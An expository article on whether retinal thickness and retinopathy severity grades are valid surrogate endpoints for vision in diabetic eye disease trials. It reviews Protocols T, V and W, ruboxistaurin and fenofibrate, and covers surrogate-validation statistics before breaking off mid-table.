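The Protocol T analysis, which used individual measurements from one carefully run trial, found a real but weak relationship between retinal thickness and visual acuity. *Relationship Between Macular Thickness and Visual Acuity* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a review of 41 studies of VEGF blockers covering 2,667 eyes, found no significant relationship, but it is much weaker evidence. Its confidence interval doesn't fit its estimate, and its table gives the same thickness after treatment, 471.45 ± 129.69 microns, for a Japanese study of aflibercept and a Korean study of ranibizumab. Several other pairs of studies also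 have identical figures, which suggests copying errors.

### Comparing treatments

A weak correlation between retinal thickness and sight across patients doesn't rule out thickness as a surrogate, since individual differences may average out when researchers compare whole treatment groups. Thickness can serve as a surrogate in a trial only if the treatment that thins the retina more also improves sight more.

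In Protocol T, whether the drug that thinned the retina more also improved sight more depended on how well patients saw at the start. *Combination of Anti-VEGF and Laser Photocoagulation for Diabetic Macular Edema* gives the average thinning at two years as 171 microns with aflibercept, 149 with ranibizumab and 126 with bevacizumab. Among eyes with poorer initial acuity, aflibercept also improved sight more than bevacizumab did. But Wang and colleagues point out that in eyes that started at around 20/40, acuity improved equally with all three drugs, even though the retina stayed thicker with bevacizumab. This may be partly because eyes that already see well have less room to improve.

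*Anatomical–Functional Dissociation in Diabetic Macular Edema* (Başkan and Evcimen, 2026) compared two ways of scheduling injections at a hospital in eastern Turkey, with about 400 patients in each group. One group had an injection at every scheduled visit, and doctors lengthened the gaps between visits while the macula stayed dry. The other group had injections only when doctors saw signs of active disease.

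| After five years | Scheduled injections | Injections as needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of injections | 25.1 | 16.4 |
| Average thinning, microns | 172 | 114 |
| Average gain in letters | 6.2 | 6.9 |

The scheduled group's retinas thinned by 58 microns more. Browning and colleagues found a difference of 4.4 letters per 100 microns between eyes, and at that rate the scheduled group should have gained about two and a half letters more. But it gained slightly less, and the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is an advantage of only one letter. The researchers estimated that thinning beyond about 150 microns brought no further improvement in sight.

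However, doctors chose the schedule for each patient, partly according to how severe the disease was and how reliably they expected the patient to attend. Başkan and Evcimen matched the groups on 14 characteristics, but matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. They also left out everyone who didn't complete five years. The study is a reason to doubt that a drier macula always means better sight, but showing that it doesn't would take a randomized trial.

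In *Anatomic biomarkers as potential endpoints in diabetic macular edema*, Couturier, Wykoff and colleagues (2025) looked for a better measurement than thickness at the center. They reviewed 105 studies and chose macular volume, the amount of tissue and fluid across a wider area, for statistical analysis. The correlation between volume and acuity was 0.58, but the correlation between treatment effects on the two was only 0.32 and not statistically significant (P = 0.19).

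The second figure is the relevant one for a surrogate. Two measurements can improve together in study after study simply because most patients received an effective drug, even if the drug that improves one measurement more doesn't improve the other more. The review's title calls macular volume a "key surrogate", which is a stronger claim than this result supports, and the researchers urge caution.

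### Why a drier macula may not see better

Bressler and colleagues didn't investigate why the relationship was so weak. Other research suggests several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same eye.

Damage to the light-sensing cells can also reduce visual acuity. Total retinal thickness includes both fluid, which treatment can remove, and nerve tissue, which the eye needs. In *Relationship between Outer Retinal Layers Thickness and Visual Acuity*, Wong, Lee and colleagues (2015) separately measured the layers that contain the light-sensing cells in 78 patients. The thickness of those layers had a correlation of 0.65 with acuity, compared with 0.34 for the whole retina. Squaring these correlations gives 42% of the variation in acuity for the outer layers and 12% for the whole retina. The study was small and looked at patients only once, so it doesn't show that the thickness of the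 outer layers would track the effect of a treatment.

Measuring total retinal thickness can make damage look like improvement, because the retina thins both when fluid drains and when tissue wastes away. The microaneurysm count has a similar flaw, since a microaneurysm can disappear when its capillary closes.

Closed capillaries may also weaken the link between thickness and sight. A drug can stop the remaining vessels from leaking, but the part of the macula that has lost its blood supply may still work poorly. Sadda, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship between duration and extent of oedema and visual acuity outcome*, list poor blood supply to the macula among the possible reasons why patients respond so differently to the same drug, but they had no measurements of it.

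How long the retina has been swollen probably matters too. In RISE and RIDE, two randomized trials of ranibizumab, some patients had sham injections for two years before they received the drug. Sadda and colleagues report that these patients then gained an average of 2.8 letters in a year. Patients who had ranibizumab from the start gained about 11 letters in their first year. Long-standing swelling can disrupt the layers of the retina and kill nerve cells, and drying the retina later doesn't reverse that damage.

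If duration matters, a single scan will miss much of the eye's history. Two analyses of Protocol I, an earlier DRCR trial of ranibizumab and laser, seem to support this, although both need careful reading. Allergan, a drug company, sponsored the first, and its employees helped write both.

Dugel, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Association between early anatomic response to anti-vascular endothelial growth factor therapy*, divided 335 eyes by how much the retina had thinned after 12 weeks. Eyes with at least 20% thinning gained 11.5 letters by the end of the first year, and the rest gained 4.8. After statistical adjustment, the gap fell to 1.6 letters and was no longer significant.

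The analysis adjusted for age, initial acuity and thickness, the number of treatments, and the change in acuity at 12 weeks. If thinning does improve sight, much of the improvement may already have happened by 12 weeks, and the adjustment would remove it from the estimated effect of thinning. So the analysis shows that an early scan adds little information to an early eye test, but it doesn't show that thinning is useless.

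Sadda and colleagues instead added up the swelling in 367 eyes over the first year. After adjustment, the quarter of eyes with the most swelling had gained 9.3 fewer letters by the third year than the quarter with the least. *Anti-VEGF therapy for the long-term management of diabetic macular edema* cites this study as evidence that swelling measured over time is more informative than a single reading.

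But the unadjusted gains were almost the same, at 8.2 and 9.1 letters, so the 9.3-letter gap depends heavily on the statistical model. Some adjustment was reasonable, because the most swollen eyes started with worse sight and had more room to improve. But the size of the effect is hard to trust, because the model also adjusted for the number of injections patients went on to receive, which depended on how their eyes were responding.

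Acuity can also decline while thickness stays the same. The DRCR network followed 317 of the Protocol T patients for five years. Healio's *VA still improved at 5 years in Protocol T extension study* (2020) reports that their acuity fell between the second and fifth years with no significant change in thickness, though their average acuity was still better than at the start of the trial.

Finally, eye charts are imprecise. According to *Remote web-based self-assessment of visual acuity versus ETDRS*, studies have found that scores on the ETDRS chart vary by about 7 to 9 letters in either direction. Random error weakens correlations, so the true relationship between retinal thickness and visual acuity must be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

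The size of the correction is easy to estimate. If 95% of repeat tests fall within eight letters of the first, the error in a measured change has a standard deviation of about four letters. In Protocol I, the changes in acuity over a year had a standard deviation of roughly 11 letters. Applying these figures to the Protocol T correlation gives:

corrected correlation ≈ 0.36 / √(1 − 4²/11²) ≈ 0.39

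The shared variation rises from 13% to about 15%. Thickness measurements also have some error, but OCT is quite repeatable, so measurement error probably explains only a small part of the gap.

### Looking for a better scan measurement

Modern scans show more than thickness, and researchers have looked for a feature that predicts sight better. *Baseline Optical Coherence Tomography Biomarkers Associated with Visual Acuity* (2025) reviewed 27 studies of 75 such features. One is a break in the bright lines that mark healthy light-sensing cells. Eyes with this damage before treatment read about 10 fewer letters at six months than eyes without it, and 7 or 8 fewer at a year. Eyes with disorganized inner retinal layers read 6 fewer at six months and about 7 fewer at a year. Most of these estimates come from a single study of 196 eyes.

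A large reanalysis of Protocol T found that such features, including disorganized inner or outer layers, fatty deposits and retinal volume, did not reliably predict results over five years. Michael Ip, whose group remeasured the original scans, describes the work in Ophthalmology Times' *Rethinking OCT biomarkers in DME* (2026). Poorer initial acuity did predict a gain of at least ten letters, and a thicker retina at the start predicted thinning of at least 20%.

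These results conflict less than they seem to, because the review found features that predict how well an eye will see, while Ip's group tried to predict how much it would improve. An eye with damaged cells may see worse than others both before and after treatment and still gain as many letters. Damage on a scan may therefore be a useful prognostic marker, but the review found no feature that predicted a change in acuity with even moderate certainty.

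The two predictors that worked did so partly because an eye that starts with poor acuity has more letters to gain, and a very thick retina has more microns to lose. Starting acuity predicted the change in acuity, and starting thickness predicted the change in thickness, but neither stood out as a predictor of change in the other.

### Early trials and approval trials

Bressler and colleagues concluded that thickness should not replace acuity in phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies run to win approval. They also advised doctors not to use a change in thickness to tell patients how much their sight will change. But according to Ophthalmology Times, they thought using thickness as a surrogate in earlier-phase trials "seems reasonable", because thickness and acuity generally improve or worsen together.

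The distinction makes sense because the trials have different purposes. An early trial tests whether a drug has any effect in the eye. Thickness is quick to measure and doesn't depend on the patient's effort in reading an eye chart, so a small trial can detect a drop in it within weeks. If the drug doesn't improve sight, a later trial that measures acuity will show this. After a phase 3 trial there may be no such check, and patients could receive years of injections that reduce the swelling in their retinas without improving their sight.

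Thickness is also useful in everyday care. After the first few months of injections, doctors in the DRCR trials used changes in acuity or thickness to decide whether an eye needed another injection. A scan can show that fluid is returning, which is a reason to consider treatment even though the scan can't predict how many letters of acuity the treatment will save.

### Swollen maculas in eyes that see well

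Many people with macular edema have good sight. Baker and colleagues cite an American survey in which 84% of people with the condition could see 20/40 or better in the affected eye. They also note that up to 60% of eyes with untreated central edema don't lose three lines on an eye chart within five years. Many doctors gave injections to such eyes anyway because they feared that patients would lose some of their sight if treatment was delayed.

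Baker and colleagues tested this in Protocol V, a randomized trial of 702 adults with edema at the center of the macula and acuity of 20/25 or better. One group received aflibercept injections from the start, the second received laser treatment, and the third was only observed. Doctors started aflibercept in the second and third groups if acuity fell by ten letters at any visit, or by five to nine letters at two visits in a row. Increased swelling alone was not a reason to start it.

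| At two years | Aflibercept first | Laser first | Observation first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started aflibercept after losing letters | Not applicable | 25% | 34% |
| Lost at least 5 letters | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Lost at least 15 letters | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Had acuity of 20/20 or better | 77% | 71% | 66% |
| Average change in thickness, microns | −48 | −41 | −42 |

The groups did not differ significantly in the main outcome, a loss of at least five letters, and average acuity was still 20/20 in all three groups. Two-thirds of the people under observation never needed the drug, while those who started on it had a median of eight injections, at an average Medicare cost of $1,850 each. If an eye sees well and doctors keep checking it, swelling on a scan is therefore not enough reason to start injections at once. A 2026 review, *Endocrinology concepts for diabetic retinopathy care*, still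 cites the trial in support of observing selected patients.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from injections in these eyes. The confidence interval includes a rate of sight loss up to 11 percentage points lower with immediate aflibercept than with observation. More people in the aflibercept group also had 20/20 vision at the end, although this was one of several secondary outcomes. Almost half of the participants reported visual problems, presumably due to the edema, even though they did well on the eye chart.

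In Protocol V, the maculas under observation also got thinner, by an average of 42 microns, so the trial doesn't prove that drying the macula has no benefit. Some of those eyes had received aflibercept by then, and swelling also fluctuates, so eyes that join a trial when they are swollen will tend to be less swollen later. Without a comparison group, researchers might have attributed all 42 microns to a drug.

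After adjustment, the difference in retinal thickness between immediate aflibercept and observation was only about 13 microns. At 4.4 letters per 100 microns, this would correspond to about half a letter of acuity. The measured difference in acuity was 1.3 letters, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.8. Thickness changed by such similar amounts in the two groups that the trial couldn't test whether a larger change would have improved sight.

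The groups differed more on the retinopathy severity scale. Over two years, 4% of eyes in the aflibercept group worsened by at least two steps, compared with 11% under observation. This result was exploratory and of borderline significance, but it raised the possibility that early injections slow the underlying disease. A later DRCR trial, Protocol W, tested that possibility directly.

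## The retinopathy severity scale: aflibercept and ruboxistaurin

The FDA accepts a large enough change on the retinopathy severity scale, but not a thinner retina, as evidence that a drug works. Yet in trials of two drugs, the effect on the disease didn't match the effect on sight. In Protocol W, aflibercept injections slowed the disease but didn't give patients better visual acuity. Ruboxistaurin, a tablet, seemed to protect sight without slowing the disease on the scale.

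### Injections before complications appear

On the ETDRS scale, level 10 means no retinopathy, level 61 mild proliferative disease, and level 85 advanced proliferative disease. The numbers are only labels, and trials count steps from one level to the next. An eye that goes from 53 to 47 and then to 43 has improved by two steps.

For Protocol W, the DRCR network recruited 328 adults with eyes at levels 43 to 53 (moderate to severe, but not yet proliferative) and no edema at the center of the macula. *Four-Year Visual Outcomes in the Protocol W Randomized Trial of Intravitreous Aflibercept* (Maturi, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) reports that 200 eyes received preventive aflibercept and 199 received sham injections, which contain no drug. The treated eyes had eight scheduled injections over two years, and injections continued for two more years unless the retinopathy had improved to mild.

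Eyes in both groups received aflibercept as rescue treatment if they developed high-risk proliferative disease, or central edema with some vision loss. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Preventing Complications of DR Part 2* quotes Raj Maturi, who chaired the trial, as saying it had "an anatomic endpoint at two years and visual endpoint at year 4".

| | Preventive aflibercept | Sham |
| --- | --- | --- |
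| **By two years** | | |
| Proliferative disease | 13.5% | 33.2% |
| Central edema with loss of sight | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| Either complication | 16.3% | 43.5% |
| Average change in acuity, letters | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| **By four years** | | |
| Either complication | 33.9% | 56.9% |
| Average change in acuity, letters | −2.7 | −2.4 |

The drug reduced complications, with a hazard ratio of 0.32 at two years and 0.40 at four. But after adjustment, the preventive group's average acuity was only half a letter better at two years and half a letter worse at four, and neither difference was significant. The National Eye Institute's *Early anti-VEGF treatment of diabetic retinopathy yields no benefit to visual acuity* (2023) reports that rates of vision loss didn't differ significantly either, which matters because an average can hide a few people who lose a lot of sight.

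Some patients in the sham group had worse vision for a while. Edema counted as a complication only if the patient had lost at least ten letters at one visit, or at least five at two visits in a row. More sham eyes met that criterion, yet the groups had similar acuity at the two-year and four-year visits, presumably because rescue treatment restored most of the lost letters.

Prevention also took many more injections. According to the National Eye Institute, the preventive group had an average of 11 over four years and the sham group an average of three, including rescue treatment. Dividing the eight additional injections by the difference in complications gives:

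8 / (0.569 − 0.339) ≈ 35 additional injections for each complication prevented

Each injection carries a small risk to the eye, and even with preventive treatment about a third of eyes developed a complication.

### What rescue treatment does to a surrogate

The main defense of the severity scale is that doctors in Protocol W treated complications before they could cause lasting damage, and did so far more often in the sham group. Severity may still predict vision loss in untreated eyes.

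A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose preventive aflibercept affects sight only by preventing complications. Then:

difference in average acuity = difference in complication rates × letters lost per complication

If an untreated complication lowered visual acuity by 15 letters on average, the groups would have differed by 0.23 × 15, or about 3.5 letters. If rescue treatment cut the lasting loss to two letters, the difference would shrink to about half a letter. At four years, the 97.5% confidence interval ran from 2.3 letters worse with preventive treatment to 1.3 letters better. The interval therefore excludes a benefit of 3.5 letters but not one of half a letter.

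So a marker can predict sight in one system of care and lose much of its value as a surrogate in another. Preventing complications might save more sight where patients often miss appointments or can't get injections, but Protocol W couldn't test this because its participants had regular examinations and prompt treatment.

A trial without rescue treatment would answer the question, but it would mean watching patients go blind from a treatable disease. Chong (2024), in *Edridge Green Lecture 2022*, describes a similar problem in wet age-related macular degeneration, another disease in which vessels leak into the retina. Rescue treatment makes a placebo group more acceptable there, but investigators differ in how much loss of sight they tolerate before giving it, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

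Four years may also have been too short. Retinopathy develops over decades, and the case for the scale rests on what it predicts 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Protocol W figures give little sign of a growing advantage. Among eyes that had no complication by year two, the share that developed one by year four was roughly:

preventive aflibercept: (33.9 − 16.3) / (100 − 16.3) ≈ 21%

sham: (56.9 − 43.5) / (100 − 43.5) ≈ 24%

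Nearly all of the drug's advantage therefore came in the first two years. The later comparison is somewhat biased against the drug, because the most vulnerable sham eyes had already dropped out of it and some treated eyes had stopped injections after improving. Still, the figures are consistent with the drug partly delaying complications, and a longer trial wouldn't necessarily show a benefit to acuity.

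The eye chart may also have missed a benefit, because it tests only central vision. Proliferative disease and its laser treatment can both damage side vision. At the 2022 Mary Tyler Moore workshop, Ulrich Luhmann of the drug company Roche described a trial in eyes at levels 47 to 53 that used five tests of visual function. Levine and colleagues report that about 70% of patients had an abnormal result on at least one of them.

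That figure should be compared with the rate expected in healthy people, who would also have five chances of an abnormal result. In the trial, a result was abnormal if it fell outside the 5th or 95th percentile of a healthy group. If each test flags one healthy person in ten, and the tests are independent, about 41% of healthy people (1 − 0.9⁵) would have at least one abnormal result. The patients' rate was well above that, so many of them probably had vision problems that an acuity score can miss. It is unknown whether early aflibercept would have prevented those problems.

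For most treatment decisions, though, Protocol W's comparison was the right one. A doctor deciding whether to inject such an eye today can instead monitor it and treat any complication promptly. Early injections did not produce better acuity than that approach over four years. Maturi and colleagues concluded that preventive treatment of this kind may not be generally warranted.

### Ruboxistaurin

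High blood sugar can overactivate protein kinase C beta, an enzyme that helps regulate the retina's blood vessels. Ruboxistaurin blocks this enzyme. Because the drug was a tablet, doctors hoped to give it for years to people with non-proliferative disease. In Ocular Surgery News' *Lilly weighing options after FDA requests additional trial for Arxxant* (2006), the retina specialist Carl Regillo compared this to taking Lipitor for high cholesterol. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had proposed Arxxant as the brand name.

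The first large trial, PKC-DRS, assigned 252 people with moderately severe to very severe non-proliferative retinopathy to a placebo or one of three doses of ruboxistaurin for three years or more. *The effect of ruboxistaurin on visual loss* (Aiello, 2005) reported no significant effect on retinopathy progression. But patients on the highest dose, 32 mg a day, were less likely to suffer moderate visual loss, defined as 15 letters or more (hazard ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.80).

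The result was weaker for sustained loss, which is less likely to reflect a single poor eye-chart result. The overall difference wasn't significant (P = .226). A benefit appeared only in eyes that already had definite macular edema, where 10% of those on the highest dose had a sustained loss, compared with 25% on placebo.

The main outcome of a second trial, PKC-DRS2, was sustained moderate visual loss, defined as a loss of at least 15 letters that lasted at least six months. *Effect of ruboxistaurin on visual loss in patients with diabetic retinopathy* (Aiello, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reports results for 685 patients randomly assigned to 32 mg of the drug a day or a placebo for three years. Sustained moderate visual loss occurred in 5.5% of patients on the drug and 9.1% on placebo (P = .034). Gains of at least 15 letters were more common on the drug, at 4.9% against 2.4%.

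Macular edema probably explains how the drug could protect sight without changing severity. In PKC-DRS2, edema was less likely to spread close to the center of the macula in patients on ruboxistaurin, and their eyes were 26% less likely to need a first laser treatment for it. The severity scale grades mainly vessel lesions and doesn't adequately reflect edema. A drug that protects sight by limiting edema could therefore look useless in a trial that measured only severity.

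This case is less secure than Protocol W, however. PKC-DRS divided its 252 patients among four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on severity. The benefit to sight in PKC-DRS2 also rests on few people. If the two groups were the same size, about 31 patients on placebo had a sustained loss and 19 on the drug. A simple comparison of the percentages gives:

standard error ≈ √(0.073 × 0.927 × 2/342) ≈ 0.020

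difference / standard error ≈ 0.036 / 0.020 ≈ 1.8

That corresponds to a two-tailed P value of about .07. The published value of .034 may come from a more sensitive analysis, but with either value, different outcomes in a few patients could have changed whether the result was statistically significant.

### Ruboxistaurin at the FDA

Lilly's application included two three-year phase 3 trials, according to the Pink Sheet's *Lilly Arxxant woes continue*. In August 2006 the FDA sent Lilly an "approvable" letter, meaning it might approve the drug if the company met further conditions. The following month the FDA asked for another three-year phase 3 trial to provide more evidence of efficacy. Eli Lilly (2006) estimated that this would take up to five years.

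Ocular Surgery News' *FDA denies Lilly's appeal of its ruling necessitating additional Arxxant trial* (2007) reports that Lilly lost its appeal and said in March 2007 that it would not take it further. Lilly withdrew its European application the same week. The European Medicines Agency's *Arxxant* explains that the agency's committee had provisionally decided against approval. The committee thought the main trial had not adequately proved the drug's effectiveness, and it was worried about side effects, particularly heart rhythm disturbances.

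The main trial in the European application for ruboxistaurin measured loss of vision, and the committee objected to the strength of the evidence. The public statements therefore don't support the idea that regulators preferred a grading scale to patients' sight. Chong explains that for a common disease, companies usually run two similar pivotal trials, and both have to succeed. Ruboxistaurin had one trial that met its main visual outcome and an earlier one with mixed results, which probably made regulators cautious.

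### How a two-step improvement became grounds for approval

The evidence behind the scale comes largely from the years before VEGF blockers. Retinal Physician's *The Evolution of Clinical Trial Endpoints for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes how researchers used the Wisconsin studies and the ETDRS eyes whose laser treatment was deferred to work out how many steps of worsening strongly predicted proliferative and sight-threatening disease. Wiley Chambers of the FDA told the 2022 workshop that the scale is acceptable because ten years of data support its use in preventing vision loss. Any replacement would need similar data.

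The FDA is stricter about some other measures. Chambers said a company can't use the number of patients who receive laser or injections as an endpoint, because personal and economic circumstances affect who gets treated. The appearance of new vessels counts only if the eye started more than three steps away from that stage. Every eye in Protocol W started within three steps of level 61, so new vessels wouldn't have counted in that trial.

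Chong says that the FDA used improvement of at least two steps on the retinopathy severity scale to approve both ranibizumab and aflibercept for diabetic retinopathy. In RISE and RIDE, the ranibizumab trials in macular edema, 36% of patients on the drug improved by that much, compared with 5% of those on sham injections, according to *Recent Advancements in the Medical Treatment of Diabetic Retinal Disease*.

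PANORAMA tested aflibercept in 402 people with moderately severe to severe non-proliferative retinopathy and no macular edema. *Update on Management of Non-proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy without Diabetic Macular Edema* gives these results at two years:

| | Every 16 weeks | Every 8 weeks, then as needed | Sham |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improved by at least two steps | 62.2% | 50.0% | 12.8% |
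| Developed a sight-threatening complication or central edema | 16.3% | 18.7% | 50.4% |

The groups whose severity improved more also had far fewer complications, which supports the scale. Newer trials show the same pattern. In a trial of the VEGF blocker tarcocimab tedromer, 62.5% of treated patients improved by at least two steps in 48 weeks, compared with 3.3% on sham, and 2.4% had complications, compared with 15.8% on sham (Retinal Physician's *GLOW2 Trial Meets Primary Secondary Endpoints*).

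But the older studies mostly followed eyes as they got worse, while these approvals relied on eyes that a drug had made look better, so the risk at a given level may differ. An eye that has always been at level 43 may have healthier capillaries than one that went from 53 to 43 on injections. Retinal Physician reports that lesions can fade after treatment while closed capillaries stay closed, and that grades reached with VEGF blockers seem less stable than the same grades in untreated eyes. At the 2022 workshop, Dolly Chang of the drug company Genentech said that eyes whose disease is mild because of these drugs tend to get worse faster once treatment stops than eyes with naturally mild disease.

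It is also unclear how large an effect on the scale needs to be. In its edema trials, faricimab, another injection, changed severity about as much as aflibercept did, but the FDA didn't approve it for retinopathy. Chong suggests this was because the trials had no untreated group and the FDA has no agreed margin for deciding that one drug's effect on severity is close enough to another's.

European regulators have been more reluctant. According to Chong, ranibizumab is the only VEGF blocker approved in Europe for retinopathy itself, and only for proliferative disease. He doesn't know exactly why, but suggests that the authorities may want something other than a two-step improvement. The ranibizumab approval may have depended on Protocol S, a DRCR trial that showed some improvement in visual function.

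Kerstin Wickström of the Icelandic Medicines Agency, speaking for herself, gave a possible rationale at the 2022 workshop. She said that correlation with an established outcome isn't enough for a surrogate in an approval trial, because the company also has to show that the change leads to a benefit that matters to patients. She imagined a doctor telling a patient that a drug had side effects and had slowed the disease by 20%, but that nobody knew whether it would prevent any loss of sight.

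American doctors don't seem convinced either. Chang cited a 2021 survey in which only about a quarter of retina specialists said they would consider VEGF blockers for severe non-proliferative disease without edema. The usual care is still observation, even though the FDA has approved two drugs for these eyes.

### Objections at the workshops

Ramin Tadayoni complained at the 2023 workshop that the scale's predictions are out of date. Speakers at the 2022 meeting were more concerned with what the scale leaves out. Jennifer Sun pointed out that it grades only blood vessels and covers only the central 90 degrees of the retina, although newer cameras capture 200. In one DRCR study, lesions mainly in the periphery of the retina predicted worsening regardless of the eye's initial grade, but only when doctors used dye to photograph them.

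Chang argued that the scale may also hold back drugs that work in new ways. It doesn't fully capture nerve damage or poor blood supply, so a drug that protected nerve cells might preserve sight without changing the grade. Luhmann agreed that the scale suits drugs that act on vessels. He added that grades can vary by a step in either direction and that regulators still ask for other evidence that patients benefit, without clearly defining what they want.

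Chang and Luhmann worked for companies that develop eye drugs and would gain from endpoints that are easier to meet. But their objection fits the ruboxistaurin results, and Sun, who works at an academic center, raised a similar one. None of them proposed dropping the scale immediately. Luhmann wanted to update it because it "works", and Adam Glassman, who directs the DRCR network's coordinating center, said any new surrogate would need extensive trial evidence linking it to a clinical endpoint.

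Drugs that reach both eyes need a different scale. Retinal Physician describes a 17-step version that combines a person's two eyes and gives more weight to the worse one, so that a good result in one eye doesn't hide serious disease in the other. A person whose worse eye goes from level 47 to 61 has worsened by four steps even if the better eye improves from 43 to 35. The FDA's three-step threshold for these drugs applies to this scale.

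### Fenofibrate and semaglutide

Fenofibrate is a tablet that lowers blood fats. Interest in it as an eye drug began with trials testing whether it prevented heart disease. In the FIELD trial, 3.4% of people on fenofibrate needed retinal laser treatment over five years, compared with 4.9% on placebo. In the eye study of the ACCORD trial, 6.5% of people on fenofibrate and 10.2% on placebo worsened by at least three steps or needed laser treatment or eye surgery.

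*Effect of Fenofibrate on Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Preiss, Logue and colleagues, 2024) reports LENS, a trial designed to test the drug's effect on the eye directly. The trial randomly assigned 1,151 adults in Scotland with early diabetic eye disease to fenofibrate or placebo and followed them for a median of four years through the national screening program.

| Disease and treatment | Fenofibrate | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% CI) |
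| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referable disease, or treatment for it | 22.7% | 29.2% | 0.73 (0.58–0.91) |
| Referable changes in the macula | 18.6% | 25.9% | 0.66 (0.52–0.85) |
| Macular edema | 3.8% | 7.5% | 0.50 (0.30–0.84) |
| Treatment alone | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0.58 (0.31–1.06) |

LENS found no effect on sight. Visual acuity, scores on a questionnaire about everyday vision, and quality of life were similar in the two groups. But most participants had mild retinopathy and good sight, so the trial probably couldn't have detected a benefit, as Preiss and colleagues acknowledge.

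The effect on disease came mainly from fewer macular changes. Placebo patients had 37 more cases of the main outcome than fenofibrate patients, and 42 more cases of referable macular changes. Such changes can be as small as one spot of blood or fatty deposit near the center, and they often need no treatment in the short term. The halving of macular edema is more persuasive, although it was a secondary result with only 65 cases in all. The Scottish grades don't translate into steps on the ETDRS scale, so we can't tell from the trial how large fenofibrate's effect would be on that scale.

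Even so, slower progression could be enough reason to prescribe fenofibrate when it wasn't for aflibercept. Preventive aflibercept added more injections than it saved. A tablet that prevents complications could spare patients injections and laser treatment, even if those treatments would have preserved their sight anyway. LENS leaves some doubt about whether fenofibrate does this, because the confidence interval for its effect on the need for these treatments alone includes no effect. Fenofibrate also lowered a standard estimate of kidney function by about 8 points, from about 87. The drug is known to reversibly raise the blood measure used in that estimate, but the change can make it harder to monitor people already at risk of kidney disease.

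The DRCR network is running a longer trial, Protocol AF, in eyes with mild to moderately severe non-proliferative disease. BiotechHunter's *Fenofibrate for Prevention of DR Worsening* lists 560 participants and an expected completion date of December 2029. DataLookout describes six years of follow-up, which should help show whether the slower progression seen in LENS lasts.

The FOCUS trial compares semaglutide, a drug that lowers blood sugar, with placebo in people with type 2 diabetes (EU Clinical Trials Register, *Long-term effects of semaglutide on diabetic retinopathy*). Neither Protocol AF nor FOCUS seems to have published results yet on retinopathy severity or sight.

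## How a surrogate endpoint is validated

A correlation between a marker and an outcome, such as the 0.36 between changes in thickness and acuity in Protocol T, doesn't show whether a trial could measure the marker and skip the outcome. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed methods that address this question more directly, but all of them need data from randomized trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. Researchers must therefore run some of the long trials a surrogate is meant to replace before they can validate it.

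### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the definition that most later work starts from. Under this definition, a marker is a surrogate for an outcome if testing whether the treatments in a trial affect the marker is also a valid test of whether they affect the outcome. Checking this directly would take many trials, so Prentice derived conditions that researchers could check in the data they had.

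Later authors usually list four criteria. Let Z be the treatment, S the marker, T the outcome, and f(T | S) the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given marker level.

1. The treatment affects the marker: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T)
3. The marker predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T)
4. Among patients with the same marker level, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

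The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. If it holds, a doctor who knows a patient's marker level can't predict the patient's outcome any better by also knowing which treatment the patient had.

Prentice used breast cancer screening to illustrate the difficulty. Trials of mammography would finish sooner if they counted advanced cancers instead of deaths. But screened and unscreened women would need to have the same death rate, both among those with an advanced cancer and among those without one. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be wide enough to include nearly all the cancers that kill, so that screening makes no difference among women without an advanced cancer, but narrow enough that earlier screening no longer makes a difference among women who have one.

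A trial can also meet the fourth criterion just because it is small. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) applied all four criteria to a trial of interferon in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration. The marker was losing at least two lines on an eye chart at six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines at one year. Interferon turned out to be harmful, since 54% of patients on it lost at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo.

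The marker met every criterion, but it met the fourth only because the effect of interferon after adjustment for the marker was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.44, P = .34). The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.93, so a good part of the effect may have remained, and a non-significant result in 190 people can't rule that out.

The second criterion causes a different problem because it requires a clear treatment effect on the outcome. Once a trial has shown that effect, nobody needs a surrogate for that treatment.

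Even if the fourth criterion holds exactly, a change in the marker may not mean a change in the outcome. As *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* explains, the criterion guarantees only the reverse, that a treatment which changes the outcome also changes the marker. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with a three-level marker and 500 patients in each group:

| Marker level | Share with a good outcome | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
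| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Middle | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| High | 80% | 150 | 250 |

The treatment moves patients from the middle level of the marker to the high and low levels, and the gains and losses cancel out, so 280 patients in each group do well. Yet a trial that counted only patients at the high level would report 50% on treatment and 30% without it. Prentice added a restriction to exclude such cases. He thought the restriction would usually be harmless, but researchers have to justify it from what they know about the marker.

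*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for writing trial protocols, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a marker that is correlated with good outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can happen even when the treatment has no side effects, as an example with 100 people shows.

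| What the treatment does | People | Have the marker: untreated → treated | Do well: untreated → treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches the marker on, with no effect on the outcome | 40 | 0 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| Switches the marker off, and the outcome gets worse with it | 20 | 20 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Changes nothing | 40 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 → 60 | 60 → 40 |

The treatment gives the marker to 20 more people on balance, and 20 fewer do well. Investigators couldn't see the three groups, because each patient in a trial either gets the treatment or doesn't. If they randomly assigned 200 such people to two equal arms, they would see this:

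| Share who do well | Untreated | Treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
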